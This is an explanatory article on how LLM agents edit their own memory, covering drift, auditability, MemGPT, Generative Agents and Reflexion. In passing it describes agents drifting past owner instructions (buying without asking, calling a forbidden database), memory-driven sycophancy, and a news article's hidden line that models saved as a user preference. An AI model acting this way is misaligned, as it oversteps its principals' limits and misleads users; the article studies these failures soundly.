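# Self-editing memory in AI agents: how the designs work, what they may write, and how they drift

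## What it means for an agent to edit its own memory

Self-editing memory is a persistent store of text or code that an AI agent itself adds to, revises and deletes from. The agent is usually a large language model joined to a program that passes it input, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and ordinary use does not change them. New information from a task is therefore held in the context window, the text the model can read when it produces an output, and is lost when the session ends. To use that information in a later session, the agent needs a store outside the model and a program that puts some of the stored text back into the window.

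The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for weeks. Without memory, it relearns the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A larger context window only postpones these problems. Models recall material from the middle of a long input less reliably than material at either end, and long inputs take more computation to process. Du also cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, where replacing an active memory with a long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. Developers could instead train new knowledge into the weights, but each new fact then requires more training and is hard to find or remove afterwards. According to Du, most deployed agents keep their memory in external stores that people can inspect.

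### The memory cycle

The agent observes something, such as a user's message or a tool's output, and writes an entry about it, which a program stores. Later a retrieval step selects entries that seem relevant and places them in the context window. The agent acts with those entries in view, and the outcome gives it something new to write. Du puts the cycle into two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

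Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the model π produces an action a from the current input x, the current goals g and the entries that the reading function R retrieves from the memory M. The update function U then builds the next memory from M, x, a, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. Memory therefore affects each action, which in turn affects the next memory. Besides appending entries, U can summarise, merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and delete.

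*RSIAgent* (2026) follows the cycle through three case studies of an agent exploring unfamiliar environments. Each study starts from an empty directory. Every completed project produces an outcome and a memory update, and failures produce updates too. The system also consolidates its memory by replacing or supplementing earlier records with summaries and lessons that the model writes. One consolidation created two files and changed nine others, which increased the memory from 40,186 to 55,506 bytes. One of the new files was named for a failed default export in the video editor Shotcut. Another consolidation shrank the memory from 13,243 to 11,510 bytes.

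### Who makes the edits

Agents differ in what controls the update function. Under full logging, a program appends every message and tool result to a file, and the model has no control over this. The file is a raw record, an unaltered log of messages and actions from people and programs. Under a fixed extraction pipeline, a program runs at set moments to extract facts in a set format. A language model often does the extracting, but developers decide in advance when it runs and what happens to its output. Under self-editing, the model can write, revise and delete entries, and its output determines which operation runs, when, and on which entry.

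*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes self-editing as a move from memory as an immutable log to memory as a mutable asset. A developer can enable an agent to edit its memory by describing the memory operations in the prompt, or by training the model with rewards for using them well. Training can produce useful behaviours that nobody specified, such as summarising before the context window fills up, though Du notes that it is then hard to explain why the agent took a particular memory action.

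Real systems mix these arrangements. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, describes a summary of the session's history and a separate note tool with which the agent records facts, constraints, decisions and unfinished work. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tests assistants in which a program asks for notes at the end of a session and the model chooses the wording. It is therefore more useful to ask what the program and the model each decided in a given write than to classify whole systems. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), another survey, traces a development from faithfully recording events, to actively refining the records, to abstracting general strategies from many episodes. At each step, the model composes more of the stored text itself.

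### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

A write rule is any instruction, code check or permission that decides what may enter or change the store. Some write rules are only sentences in the model's prompt, such as "Save what the user has told you, never what you have inferred." A model will often follow such a rule, but nothing blocks the write when it doesn't. Other rules are enforced by the surrounding software. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a memory service that keeps notes within the authorised task and session, so the boundary does not depend on the model following an instruction. A rule enforced this way holds as long as the agent has no other route to the store.

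Models can fall well short of following a prompted rule. Cahyono gave five models a stored profile of an anxious user who likes brevity and had the user ask for a simple answer. Cahyono then added one line telling the models never to leave out information that could affect the user's safety, money or legal position, and to say so if they left details out. Answers that dropped a critical item without notice became rare, at 2% to 8%, but the models kept dropping critical items. The share of answers missing one fell only from 68% to 58% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and stayed at 26% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The instruction governed answers, not memory writes, but a prompted write rule also depends on the model following its instructions.

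Code can reliably check who is writing, where, and how much, but it has no simple test for whether a sentence is true. Designers who want such a test usually add another model as a gatekeeper that the agent cannot skip. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tried three models as gatekeepers on 391 memory entries drawn from long conversations, 78 of which the conversations did not support. The gatekeepers let in between 59% and 90% of the unsupported entries, depending on the model and the evidence it received.

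### Cumulative drift

In cumulative drift, an agent's memory, or behaviour that depends on it, gradually departs from the evidence or the original instructions over many writes. Lam and colleagues distinguish semantic, procedural and goal drift.

Semantic drift changes what an entry means. A user says they like mildly spicy food, one rewrite turns this into "likes spicy food", a later one into "loves very spicy food", and the assistant ends up recommending dishes that are too hot for them. Procedural drift changes how an agent does a task. An agent finds a convoluted workaround where a simple request to another program would do, saves the workaround as its standard method, and stops trying the simple request. Goal drift moves behaviour away from the original instructions. An owner tells an assistant to ask before buying anything. After months of noting that the owner approved purchases, the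 assistant starts buying without asking, though nobody withdrew the instruction.

The kinds of drift overlap. In a scenario that Du describes, an agent repeatedly compresses its history and, by about the third summary, loses an instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly. Losing the instruction is semantic drift, and when the agent then calls the database directly, it has also drifted from its goal.

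Lam and colleagues propose measuring semantic drift as δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K)). M is the current memory, and K is the true state of affairs, which can be approximated by a raw record. E converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim is the cosine similarity of two such lists. The measure is convenient but probably coarse. If a memory changes "plans to open an academy" to "is opening an academy", the measured drift may be small because the phrases are close in wording and topic, even though the difference may matter.

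Liu and Zhao looked for that sort of change. In one unedited case, a woman who hoped to found a sports academy was recorded in memory as building it. They also followed entries through repeated extraction and consolidation. When Google's Gemma wrote the memories, errors about when something happens rose from 8.4% at extraction to 69.7% by the fourth round, and errors about whether it was planned, uncertain or real rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Alibaba's Qwen, both rates ended above 90%. These results are observational, because the set of records and the model's settings also changed between rounds.

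Repeated rewriting does not always give results this bad. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent rewrote its text memory nightly, and its recall on questions one to ten nights old stayed between 59% and 89% with no downward trend. The rewriting did remove details, about 52 on average over ten nights, as the memory came up against its size limit. The two findings are compatible because an agent may still recall an academy long after losing the detail that it was only a hope.

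### Why the loop compounds errors

An agent that reads its own earlier writing can carry a mistake forward, whereas a bad retrieval from a fixed set of documents spoils one answer and leaves the documents unchanged. For example, if the agent summarises last week's summary instead of last week's events, it can't recover a qualification that the earlier summary dropped. Lam and colleagues model the simple case by assuming that each consolidation adds at most ε of error, so T consolidations can add as much as Tε. Periodically correcting the memory against a raw record would stop this total from growing with T, which is the idea behind SSGM, their proposal for governed memory.

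A wrong belief can also persist by changing the agent's behaviour. Du imagines an agent that wrongly concludes that a software interface always fails with a certain parameter. The agent then avoids that call, so it never collects the evidence that would overturn the belief. Even a perfect raw record is of limited help, because that evidence was never produced.

A passing remark can lead an agent to edit its memory. In Cahyono's experiments, a user chatting about something like a dinner menu or a parking form mentioned that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in 78% to 100% of cases, and GPT-6 Luna wrote a note to use gentle, reassuring language from then on. Four of the five models later left critical information out of more answers on unrelated topics, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Some of that increase came from having had any earlier chat.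 When the comparison was the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### When every entry is true

The user in that experiment did say those things, and the overgeneralising came afterwards. *The Memory Trap* (2026) makes the general point that this failure can start from an accurate record, unlike the false memories that misinformation produces in people. Checking whether entries are true would not catch it.

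*Memadapter* (2026) isolates the effect by testing only cases in which the retrieved memories were accurate and highly relevant to the task. Adding them cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that were right without memory, 19.4% became wrong with it, and in every one of those cases the wrong answer followed the memory. The cases came from benchmarks built to provoke such errors, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to everyday use, but it does show that accurate, relevant memories can cause errors. Many of these errors are sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with the user's views at the cost of accuracy. According to *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), memory makes sycophancy worse because a user's belief can influence the answer without the user having to repeat it.

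A memory entry can also affect answers on other subjects. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) calls it cross-domain leakage when memories from a completely unrelated area improperly influence an answer. It also describes a separate failure in which the memory and the request are on similar topics. For example, harmless notes about wilderness survival can make a later malicious request for instructions on starting an uncontrolled fire look innocent. Adding entries is therefore a risk even when none of them is false, because each one becomes a candidate for retrieval on every future question and can shift the agent's behaviour.

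### Four tests of auditability

An agent's memory is auditable to the extent that an outsider can read each entry, find the evidence behind it, see when the agent wrote and changed it, and undo it along with everything derived from it.

Plain text passes the reading test, unlike model weights, but readability alone is of limited use. Cahyono had users ask for a two-line summary of a news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. In every episode, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved a preference for very short answers without warnings as if it were the user's own. Anyone could read the saved note, but nothing in it showed that the preference came from a web page.

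A memory's source can be traced only if the system recorded it when the memory was written. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend recording each write's source type, time, writing agent, supporting evidence and how the content was transformed. They also recommend keeping raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions separate. Even then, the link to the source may be incomplete. Liu and Zhao found that the citations the writing model attached were insufficient for 42.5% of memories in one set of conversations and 51.0% in another, but searching the earlier history turned up support for about 60% of those memories. An auditor who checked only the attached citations would therefore discard many sound entries.

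Keeping a memory's history means that revising the memory does not destroy the previous version. The system in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) retires memories by deactivating them, so retrieval skips them but their identities and histories remain.

Undoing an entry is the hardest test, because the agent may already have folded it into a summary, drawn a lesson from it or acted on it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that a deletion has to reach every summary, search index and cached prompt that absorbed the entry. Few designs attempt this. Of the 435 works coded for the paper, 269 dealt with retrieval, 87 with validation and only 27 with rollback. The paper presents this collection as a scoped map rather than a census, but the imbalance is large. It also points out that two of the tests conflict, because a log that nobody can alter lets people check what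 happened but makes it harder to honour a user's request to be forgotten.

### Four questions for every design

Four questions help in judging how prone a design is to drift and how easy it is to audit. The first is what the model may write, such as notes about a user, code, or its own standing instructions. The second is what triggers a write, which could be a schedule, a full context window, or the model's own choice. The third is what checks the write before it takes effect, which could be a program, a test, another model, a person, or nothing. The fourth is which original record survives, so that someone can compare the memory with what happened and rebuild it if they no longer match. The fourth matters most, because without an original record neither the agent nor an auditor has anything to correct the memory against.

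In Cahyono's two-session test, the assistants write a note about the user when the first session ends. They may write anything about the user, and the note goes into the next session's prompt unchecked. That prompt does not include the conversation the note came from.

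## MemGPT: tiers of memory that the model edits by function call

*MemGPT* (Packer, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of giving a model several tiers of memory and functions for moving text between them. At the time, the release version of GPT-4 could read about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, and many open models could read half that or less. The simple remedy was to replace old messages with a summary, and to summarise again when the context window refilled. Packer, Fang and colleagues objected that this eventually leaves large gaps in what the system can recall.

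MemGPT borrows its approach from operating systems, which let a program use more memory than the machine has by moving blocks of data between fast RAM and a slower disk. MemGPT treats the context window as the RAM and databases outside it as the disk. Fixed code decides what to move in an operating system, but in MemGPT the language model makes many of those decisions by writing function calls that ordinary software then runs.

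### The five parts

In the February 2024 revision of the paper, Packer, Wooders and colleagues put three parts inside the window and two outside it.

| Part | Location | Contents | What can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | In the window | How the memory works and which functions the model can call | Nothing |
| Working context | In the window | Key facts about the user and the agent's persona, as free text of fixed maximum size | The model, by function call |
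| Message queue | In the window | A summary of older messages, then recent messages, alerts, function calls and their results | The queue manager, a program |
| Recall storage | Outside | Every message to and from the model | The queue manager |
| Archival storage | Outside | Documents and longer-term facts | The model, by function call |

The model reads everything in the window each time it runs. It reads the two outer stores only by calling a search function, which returns results a page at a time. The queue manager adds retrieved messages to the end of the queue, where they take up room like new ones. Because the model has no function for writing to recall storage, it can change its notes about a conversation but not the log.

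### One fact, written and replaced

In the paper's running example, a user mentions that their boyfriend James baked them a birthday cake. After an alert that the context window is filling up, the model outputs a function call that appends "Boyfriend named James" to the working context. On 14 February the model asks how James is doing, and the user replies that they have broken up. The model then outputs a call to a replace function that changes the old phrase to "Ex-boyfriend named James".

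The model writes each call as text, which a program called the function executor parses. If the arguments are valid, the executor runs the function and returns the result to the model. If the function fails, for instance because the working context is full, the model receives the error message and can try again, perhaps after shortening another entry. A call can carry a flag that makes the model run again at once, so it can search, read the results and make an edit before it answers the user. Without the flag, the model stops until the next event, such as a new message or a timer.

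In 2023, GPT-4 rarely made a malformed function call, but Packer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did so consistently and that popular variants of Meta's Llama 2 sometimes called functions that did not exist. The parser could catch these errors, but it checks only the form of an edit. No step compares the new entry with the user's message, so an incorrect entry such as "Boyfriend named John" would also have passed.

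An edit can also fail without an error. Letta's *Understanding memory management*, part of the documentation for the product that grew out of MemGPT, shows the code of the original append and replace functions, which Letta has since deprecated. The replace function looks for an exact match of the old text and substitutes the new text, or deletes the entry if the new text is an empty string. If the old text matches nothing, the code shown leaves the memory unchanged and returns the same empty result as a successful call. If a model slightly misquoted its note about James, the function would not tell it that he is still listed as the boyfriend.

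### What happens when the window fills

Most of the compression in MemGPT happens on a rule that the model does not control. The queue manager issues a warning when the prompt passes one threshold and clears space when it passes another. Packer and colleagues suggest 70% and 100% of the window, with the queue manager evicting about half a window's worth of messages each time. For GPT-4's window of 8,192 tokens, the sequence runs as follows:

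1. At about 5,734 tokens (70%), the queue manager inserts a warning into the queue. The model can now save whatever seems important to the working context or archival storage.
2. At 8,192 tokens (100%), the queue manager evicts the oldest messages, about 4,096 tokens' worth, whether or not the model has saved anything from them.
3. The queue manager generates a new summary from the old summary and the evicted messages, and puts it at the head of the queue.
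4. The evicted messages remain in recall storage indefinitely.

If the system instructions take about 1,000 tokens and an average message takes 50, as the paper estimates, the warning comes after about 95 messages and the first flush after about 144. These figures leave out the space that the working context and the summary occupy. Each flush removes around 82 messages, so the next comes about 82 messages later, and the tenth comes at roughly message 880. Someone who exchanges a hundred messages a day with the agent would reach the tenth flush in nine days.

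### Summaries of summaries

By then, a detail from the first day has passed through ten summaries. The first summary drew on the original message, but each later one drew only on the summary before it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the same loop in current coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and notes that each round can only discard more. The agent also has to choose what to keep before it receives the question it will be needed for.

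An illustrative calculation shows how quickly small losses add up. Suppose a detail has a probability p of surviving each summary, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving n summaries is pⁿ, which is very sensitive to p. Over ten summaries, the chance is about 11% if p = 0.8, 35% if p = 0.9, and 90% if p = 0.99.

Measured survival rates vary with the kind of detail. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents and found that, after every rewrite of their working memory, most models still had 92% to 100% of the values they had computed. If each rewrite kept only 92% of the values left by the one before, about 43% would remain after ten rewrites.

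Instructions did worse in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), where agents had to rebuild a command-line program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The rules appeared only in the first message. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary, and about two after the tenth.

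The simple formula does not fit these numbers. If every summary had kept two-thirds of the rules, as the first one did, under 2% would have been left after ten, but about a third were. The two averages imply that later summaries kept roughly 93% each, though this figure is imprecise because runs long enough to need ten summaries may differ from shorter ones. A rule that made it into the first summary was therefore fairly likely to survive each later one, so the first summary deserves the closest check.

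MemGPT never summarizes the developer's rules in the system instructions. It does summarize rules that a user gives in conversation, unless the model copies them into the working context in time, and summaries tend to lose such rules. In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that summaries also lose exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions early. For example, a summary may record that a drug works against several related enzymes but omit the measurements of how well it works against each.

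### Free text and a writable persona

The working context avoids repeated summarising, but it can drift in other ways. In one printed exchange from the 2023 version, a user explains their interest in Formula 1 with "speed of course, the thrill and the adrenaline". The model turns this remark about a hobby into a statement about character, saving it under the heading "Key Personality Trait" as a liking for high-speed activities "like Formula 1 racing and intense gaming sessions in CSGO". The printed exchange doesn't mention the video game. That detail may well come from an earlier exchange, but the entry has no source attached, so a reader of the memory can't tell.

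Later edits start from that wording, so the entry can drift, as in Lam and colleagues' spicy-food example. MemGPT's replace function lets the model change "enjoys high-speed activities" to "seeks out risk" without going back to what the user said.

The agent's persona can change in the same way. By default, the working context has a "human" section for the user and a "persona" section for the agent, each limited to 2,000 characters, and the model can edit both. Packer and colleagues present this as a strength because the model can revise its context to reflect an "evolving understanding of its current objectives and responsibilities". It also makes goal drift possible. If a developer writes "check with the user before booking anything" in the persona section instead of the system instructions, the agent can soften the rule with one valid function call.

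### What recall storage can repair

The full message log limits all of these errors because the agent can reread the original messages. In the paper's example, the model searches recall storage for "six flags", an amusement park, and gets three dated messages. One, almost four months old, mentions that the user and James first met there. Since the queue manager puts such results back in the queue, the next summary can include a detail that earlier summaries dropped.

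Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, call this property reversibility. They conclude from their survey of compression methods that it usually matters more than any technique for scoring what to keep. With the same amount of space, a method that can retrieve discarded material outperforms one that cannot, because it does better on questions that depend on that material.

The log helps only if the model searches it, and often nothing in the window suggests there is anything to find. Du calls this "memory blindness" and treats it as the main weakness of tiered designs. It appeared in a MemGPT experiment in which the agent opened a new conversation with a returning user and was scored on how closely its greeting matched known facts about that person. The agent scored 0.820 with only the working context and about the same, 0.817, when recall storage was added. With recall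 storage alone it scored 0.749, because the model generally did not search the log before greeting someone. In a separate test on questions about Wikipedia articles, the agent often stopped paging through search results before reaching the end.

A more recent test by Salle and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They saved each agent's full context to a file before summarising it and put the file's location in the summary. On a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, this barely changed the scores of two models and lowered a third, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores come from two runs on each of three papers, so the drop may be partly noise. The finding does not contradict Colaco and Lahjouji, because a coding agent's work is mostly on disk already and a saved transcript adds little. A personal assistant depends much more on things a user said once that exist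 nowhere else.

### The deep memory retrieval test

The paper's best-known result comes from a test of retrieval. The test used conversations in which pairs of people chatted over five sessions, each playing a consistent character. Another language model wrote a question about each conversation that only someone who remembered it could answer, such as where the two had lunch after surfing. A language model judged whether each answer agreed with the reference answer.

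GPT-4 rose from 32.1% to 92.5% with MemGPT, GPT-4 Turbo from 35.3% to 93.4%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 38.7% to 66.9%. The baselines had only a lossy summary of the five sessions, whereas MemGPT could search everything the two people had written. The test therefore compares relying on a summary with searching the original text.

The size of MemGPT's lead over GPT-4 depends on the baseline. In the 2023 version of the paper, GPT-4 scored 63.0% with a summary of all five sessions, and 79.2% with a summary of the first four and the full text of the fifth. MemGPT scored 82.4%, about three percentage points above the stronger baseline. In the revision its lead was about sixty points, mostly because the baseline changed. The revision dropped the stronger baseline, and GPT-4's score with only a summary fell from 63.0% to 32.1%, probably because the summaries were poorer. MemGPT's own score rose by about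 ten points. Neither version includes a baseline in which GPT-4 sees the whole conversation, although five sessions of about a dozen messages each come to some 3,000 tokens by the paper's own estimate and would have fit in GPT-4's context window.

At that length, a conversation would not trigger the 70% warning. The test therefore doesn't measure the quality of memory after many edits, such as whether the working context is still accurate after fifty replacements, what a tenth summary retains, or whether the persona still resembles the one the developer wrote. Colaco and Lahjouji observe that researchers carefully measure compression on single long inputs but almost never measure the repeated compression that agents perform.

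### MemGPT on the four questions

The model may write free text about the user and its own persona, and it may put any text it chooses in archival storage. It may not change the system instructions or the message log.

The model can edit its memory whenever an event makes it run, and the 70% warning prompts it to do so. The queue manager triggers every summary.

MemGPT's function executor checks the syntax of each call. It also returns any errors, such as when the working context is full, but nothing checks whether an entry or a summary is true.

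**Which original record survives?** Every message survives in recall storage in its original wording.

An outsider can read the working context and reconstruct much of its history. The queue manager logs the model's output, including its function calls, and a replace call must include the text it removes, so the log contains both the old wording and the new. An entry does not point to the message behind it, so an auditor has to search for the evidence. Removing a fact completely is harder. If the user asks the agent to forget James, the model can delete his entry from the working context, but it has no function for deleting the messages about him from recall storage, and his name may stay in the summary until a later flush leaves it out.

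## Generative Agents: importance scores and written reflections

MemGPT stores every message, but the model reads an old one only if it calls the search function, and it often doesn't. In *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), a program does the searching instead. It scores every entry in an agent's memory against the current situation and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt. The score includes an importance rating that the model gave the entry when the program stored it, so the model can influence what it reads later without editing anything.

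The agents are 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated town modelled on the game The Sims. GPT-3.5 Turbo generates what they do and say. They go to work, cook, gossip and plan parties. Park and colleagues note that describing them this way is shorthand and doesn't imply human-like agency.

### The memory stream

Each agent has a memory stream, a list of entries in plain English. Each entry has a short text, the time it was created and the time it was last retrieved. The stream starts with a one-paragraph description of the character, which a program splits into separate memories. After that, the game server sends the agent everything within its visual range, and the program stores it all, so "The refrigerator is empty" is saved alongside a conversation about a Valentine's Day party. The agent's plans and general conclusions go into the same list. The design has no function for rewriting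 an entry's text or deleting an entry.

Park and colleagues selected memories for the prompt instead of summarising them all because summaries gave bland results. When they asked Isabella, who works at the town's café, what she was passionate about, she talked about collaborations and cleanliness if the prompt contained a summary of all her experiences. With selected memories in the prompt, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events.

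### How the score works

The program computes three numbers for each entry and adds them:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

The weights α could differ, but Park and colleagues set all of them to 1.

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry, so it halves in a little under six game days.

When the program stores an entry, it sets the importance score by prompting the model to rate the entry's "likely poignancy" from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1, and a break-up and a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model rated cleaning up a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8.

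Relevance is how close the entry is in meaning to a query describing the current situation, measured by cosine similarity, which Lam and colleagues' drift formula also uses.

Before adding recency, importance and relevance, the program rescales each with (x − min) / (max − min), so that the lowest value among all the entries becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the importance ratings in a stream span the whole range from 1 to 10, each rating point adds one-ninth to the rescaled score. An entry rated 8 then scores two-thirds of a point more for importance than an entry rated 2, while relevance can add at most one point.

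The rescaling also makes the slow decay rate matter less than it seems to. After two game days without retrieval, an entry's raw recency has only fallen to 0.79, but if that is the lowest value in the stream, rescaling turns it into 0.

### When an old memory outranks a useful one

Suppose an agent with 30 days of memories is deciding where to work this evening. Two hours ago a neighbour mentioned that the library closes early today, and the model rated this memory 2 for importance. A week ago the agent went through a break-up, which the model rated 10, and the program hasn't retrieved that memory since. The relevance figures below are invented. The other figures follow from the formula, assuming that the least recently accessed memory in the stream was last accessed 30 days ago and the most recent just now.

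| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The break-up, a week ago | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.81 |
| The library closes early, two hours ago | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 1.70 |

The memory of the break-up ranks higher, although it is older and less relevant. If the prompt has room for only one of the two memories, the agent may go to the library even though it is closed.

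Retrieving an entry raises its later scores, because the program resets its time of latest retrieval. An hour later, the break-up's recency is 0.99 instead of 0.41. On the same query, the break-up would score 2.39 and the library notice still about 1.70, so the break-up's lead would grow from 0.11 to about 0.70. Many entries usually fit in a prompt, so this mostly affects entries near the cut-off, but a smaller share of entries fits as the stream grows.

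A bad rating can therefore keep a memory from being retrieved for a long time. The model rates each entry only once, before anyone knows what the entry will be needed for, and it rates poignancy rather than usefulness. A friend's remark that he can't eat nuts is not very poignant, but it matters to someone planning his party. If the remark is rated too low to be retrieved, the agent plans as if it had never heard it, even though the stream still holds an accurate and complete record.

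Later software changed parts of the formula. LangChain's *Time-Weighted Retriever*, part of a toolkit for building applications on language models, adds recency to relevance and drops the importance rating. It still measures recency from the last access, so frequently accessed entries stay "fresh", according to its documentation. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, from a library for simulations, combines importance with recency and leaves relevance for later. The model's own rating therefore makes up half of the score, whatever the agent is doing. This code appears to count an entry's age from when the agent recorded it, in which case retrieval would not refresh it.

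### How the agent writes a reflection

Observations alone left the agents poor at generalising. Asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a student named Klaus Mueller picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he met often but only in passing. Park and colleagues wanted the agent to infer from many small events that Klaus cares about research and that Maria, another student, does too. They added reflections, which are general conclusions that the model writes about the agent's stored experience:

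1. The program adds up the importance ratings of the latest events. When the sum exceeds 150, it starts a round of reflection. This happened roughly two or three times per game day.
2. The model receives the 100 most recent entries and proposes the three most salient questions they could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about.
3. The program uses each question as a query and retrieves entries for it, including earlier reflections.
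4. The model receives these entries as a numbered list. It writes five insights and gives the numbers of the entries behind each one.
5. The program stores each insight as a new entry, with pointers to the entries that the model cited.

One result was that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification (because of 1, 2, 8, 15)". With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria.

The ratings also affect how often the agent reflects. About 75 events rated 2 are enough to start a round of reflection, as are about 19 events rated 8. A model that gives higher ratings will therefore write more conclusions over the same number of events.

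Since the program retrieves earlier reflections in step 3, the model can build new ones on them. Park and colleagues call the result a tree, with observations as its leaves and broader claims about the character higher up. Their example shows how meaning can shift between levels. The stream contains an observation that Klaus "is reading a book on gentrification". A later prompt lists the statement that he "enjoys reading a book on gentrification", which Park and colleagues identify as an earlier reflection. The enjoyment is a guess, since students often read books they don't enjoy. But in the numbered list it looks just like an observation, and the model can cite it in the next round as evidence of his dedication.

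Reflections also feed into the agent's description of itself. At regular intervals, the program retrieves entries about the agent's core characteristics, occupation and feelings about recent progress. The model summarises these, and the program adds the summaries to the agent's name, age and fixed traits. The prompts for planning, reacting and conversation include this description, so a mistaken conclusion about the agent can change how it behaves. The program then records the new behaviour as observations, which are accurate but seem to confirm the mistake that caused it.

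### How believable the agents were

Park and colleagues ran the town for two game days and then asked the agents 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. They recruited 100 people online, each of whom watched a replay of one agent's life and could read its whole memory stream. Each person then took one question from each category and ranked five answers to it by believability. One answer came from the full design, three from versions with some or all of the memory switched off, and one from a crowdworker who had studied the agent and answered in its voice. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players in online games.

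| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No reflections, plans or observations | 21.21 |

Removing reflections lowered the design's TrueSkill rating by 3.01 points, and removing plans as well lowered it by a further 1.24. If Park and colleagues used TrueSkill's default settings, a 3.01-point gap means an evaluator would prefer the full design's answer to the one without reflections about 69% of the time. That is a solid advantage, but much less dramatic than the paper's headline effect of eight standard deviations between the full design and the version without memory. The headline figure divides the difference in ratings by TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as rankings accumulate, and not by how much the evaluators disagreed.

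Every version answered from the memories that the full design had accumulated, so the experiment tests whether access to reflections helps when answering. Park and colleagues think it probably understates the benefit, since a town without reflections would have developed differently. The experiment can't show whether reflections made the memory more or less accurate over those two days.

Believability is also a weak test of accuracy, because a plausible invention can rank highly. The agents rarely made up whole events, but they embellished. Isabella knew her neighbour Sam was running for mayor, and added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", which the two had never discussed. Another agent said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist. Such remarks can spread in Smallville, because an agent who hears one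 stores it as an observation, which correctly records what the speaker said even though the claim is false.

Isabella's character drifted most clearly. Other agents suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event for her Valentine's party, and she rarely turned down their ideas, although these didn't match her interests. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues blame the model's training to follow instructions, which made the agents too cooperative. The memory stream then kept the other agents' suggestions as part of her experience, so both the training and the memory probably contributed to the drift.

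Two game days include only about four to six rounds of reflection, so the experiment provides little evidence about conclusions built on many layers of earlier conclusions. Simulating even this much cost thousands of dollars, and Park and colleagues call for longer tests. They didn't measure safety. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) has since found more safety violations in agents with retrievable memory than in an agent without it.

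### Reflexion: a few lessons and a test

An agent that attempts a task can find out whether it succeeded, whereas no test can settle whether Klaus is really dedicated to his research. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has agents retry the same task using lessons from their earlier failures. An evaluator scores each attempt, and if it failed, a language model uses the transcript, the score and the existing lessons to write a new lesson for the next attempt. The memory keeps only the most recent lessons, up to a fixed limit that is usually between one and three.

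In one text-based household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug at desk 1, tried to use a lamp at desk 2, and failed. It then wrote a lesson that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and it succeeded on the next attempt. Over 12 rounds of attempts, agents that wrote lessons completed 130 of 134 such tasks, while agents that retried without lessons stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round.

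A written lesson can also add something that the raw record lacks. On 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues compared agents that could see the transcript of their latest attempt with agents that also wrote a lesson about it. Adding the lesson raised accuracy by eight percentage points over the transcript alone.

The cap limits drift by removing mistaken lessons quickly. If the agent keeps three lessons, a mistaken one is dropped after three more are written, whereas a mistaken reflection in Smallville stays in the stream permanently. An error can still outlast the lesson that introduced it, because the model reads the old lessons when it writes a new one and may repeat their mistakes. The cap also removes good lessons, so the agent can't build up much knowledge. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps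 at most three such lessons.

The success signal helps in a different way because it comes from the task. A confident but useless lesson can't turn a failure into a success, and the agent stops writing lessons once it succeeds. But the signal doesn't show whether a lesson is right. In one printed example, the agent had to identify an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* and name his best-known role in the British sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. It looked up Gorden Kaye, the sitcom's star, and answered incorrectly. It then wrote a lesson saying it should have looked up Gorden Kaye, which it had already done. On the next attempt it ignored the lesson, looked up Sam Kelly, who was in both the film and the sitcom, and answered correctly. Someone who saw only the lesson and the later success might credit the lesson.

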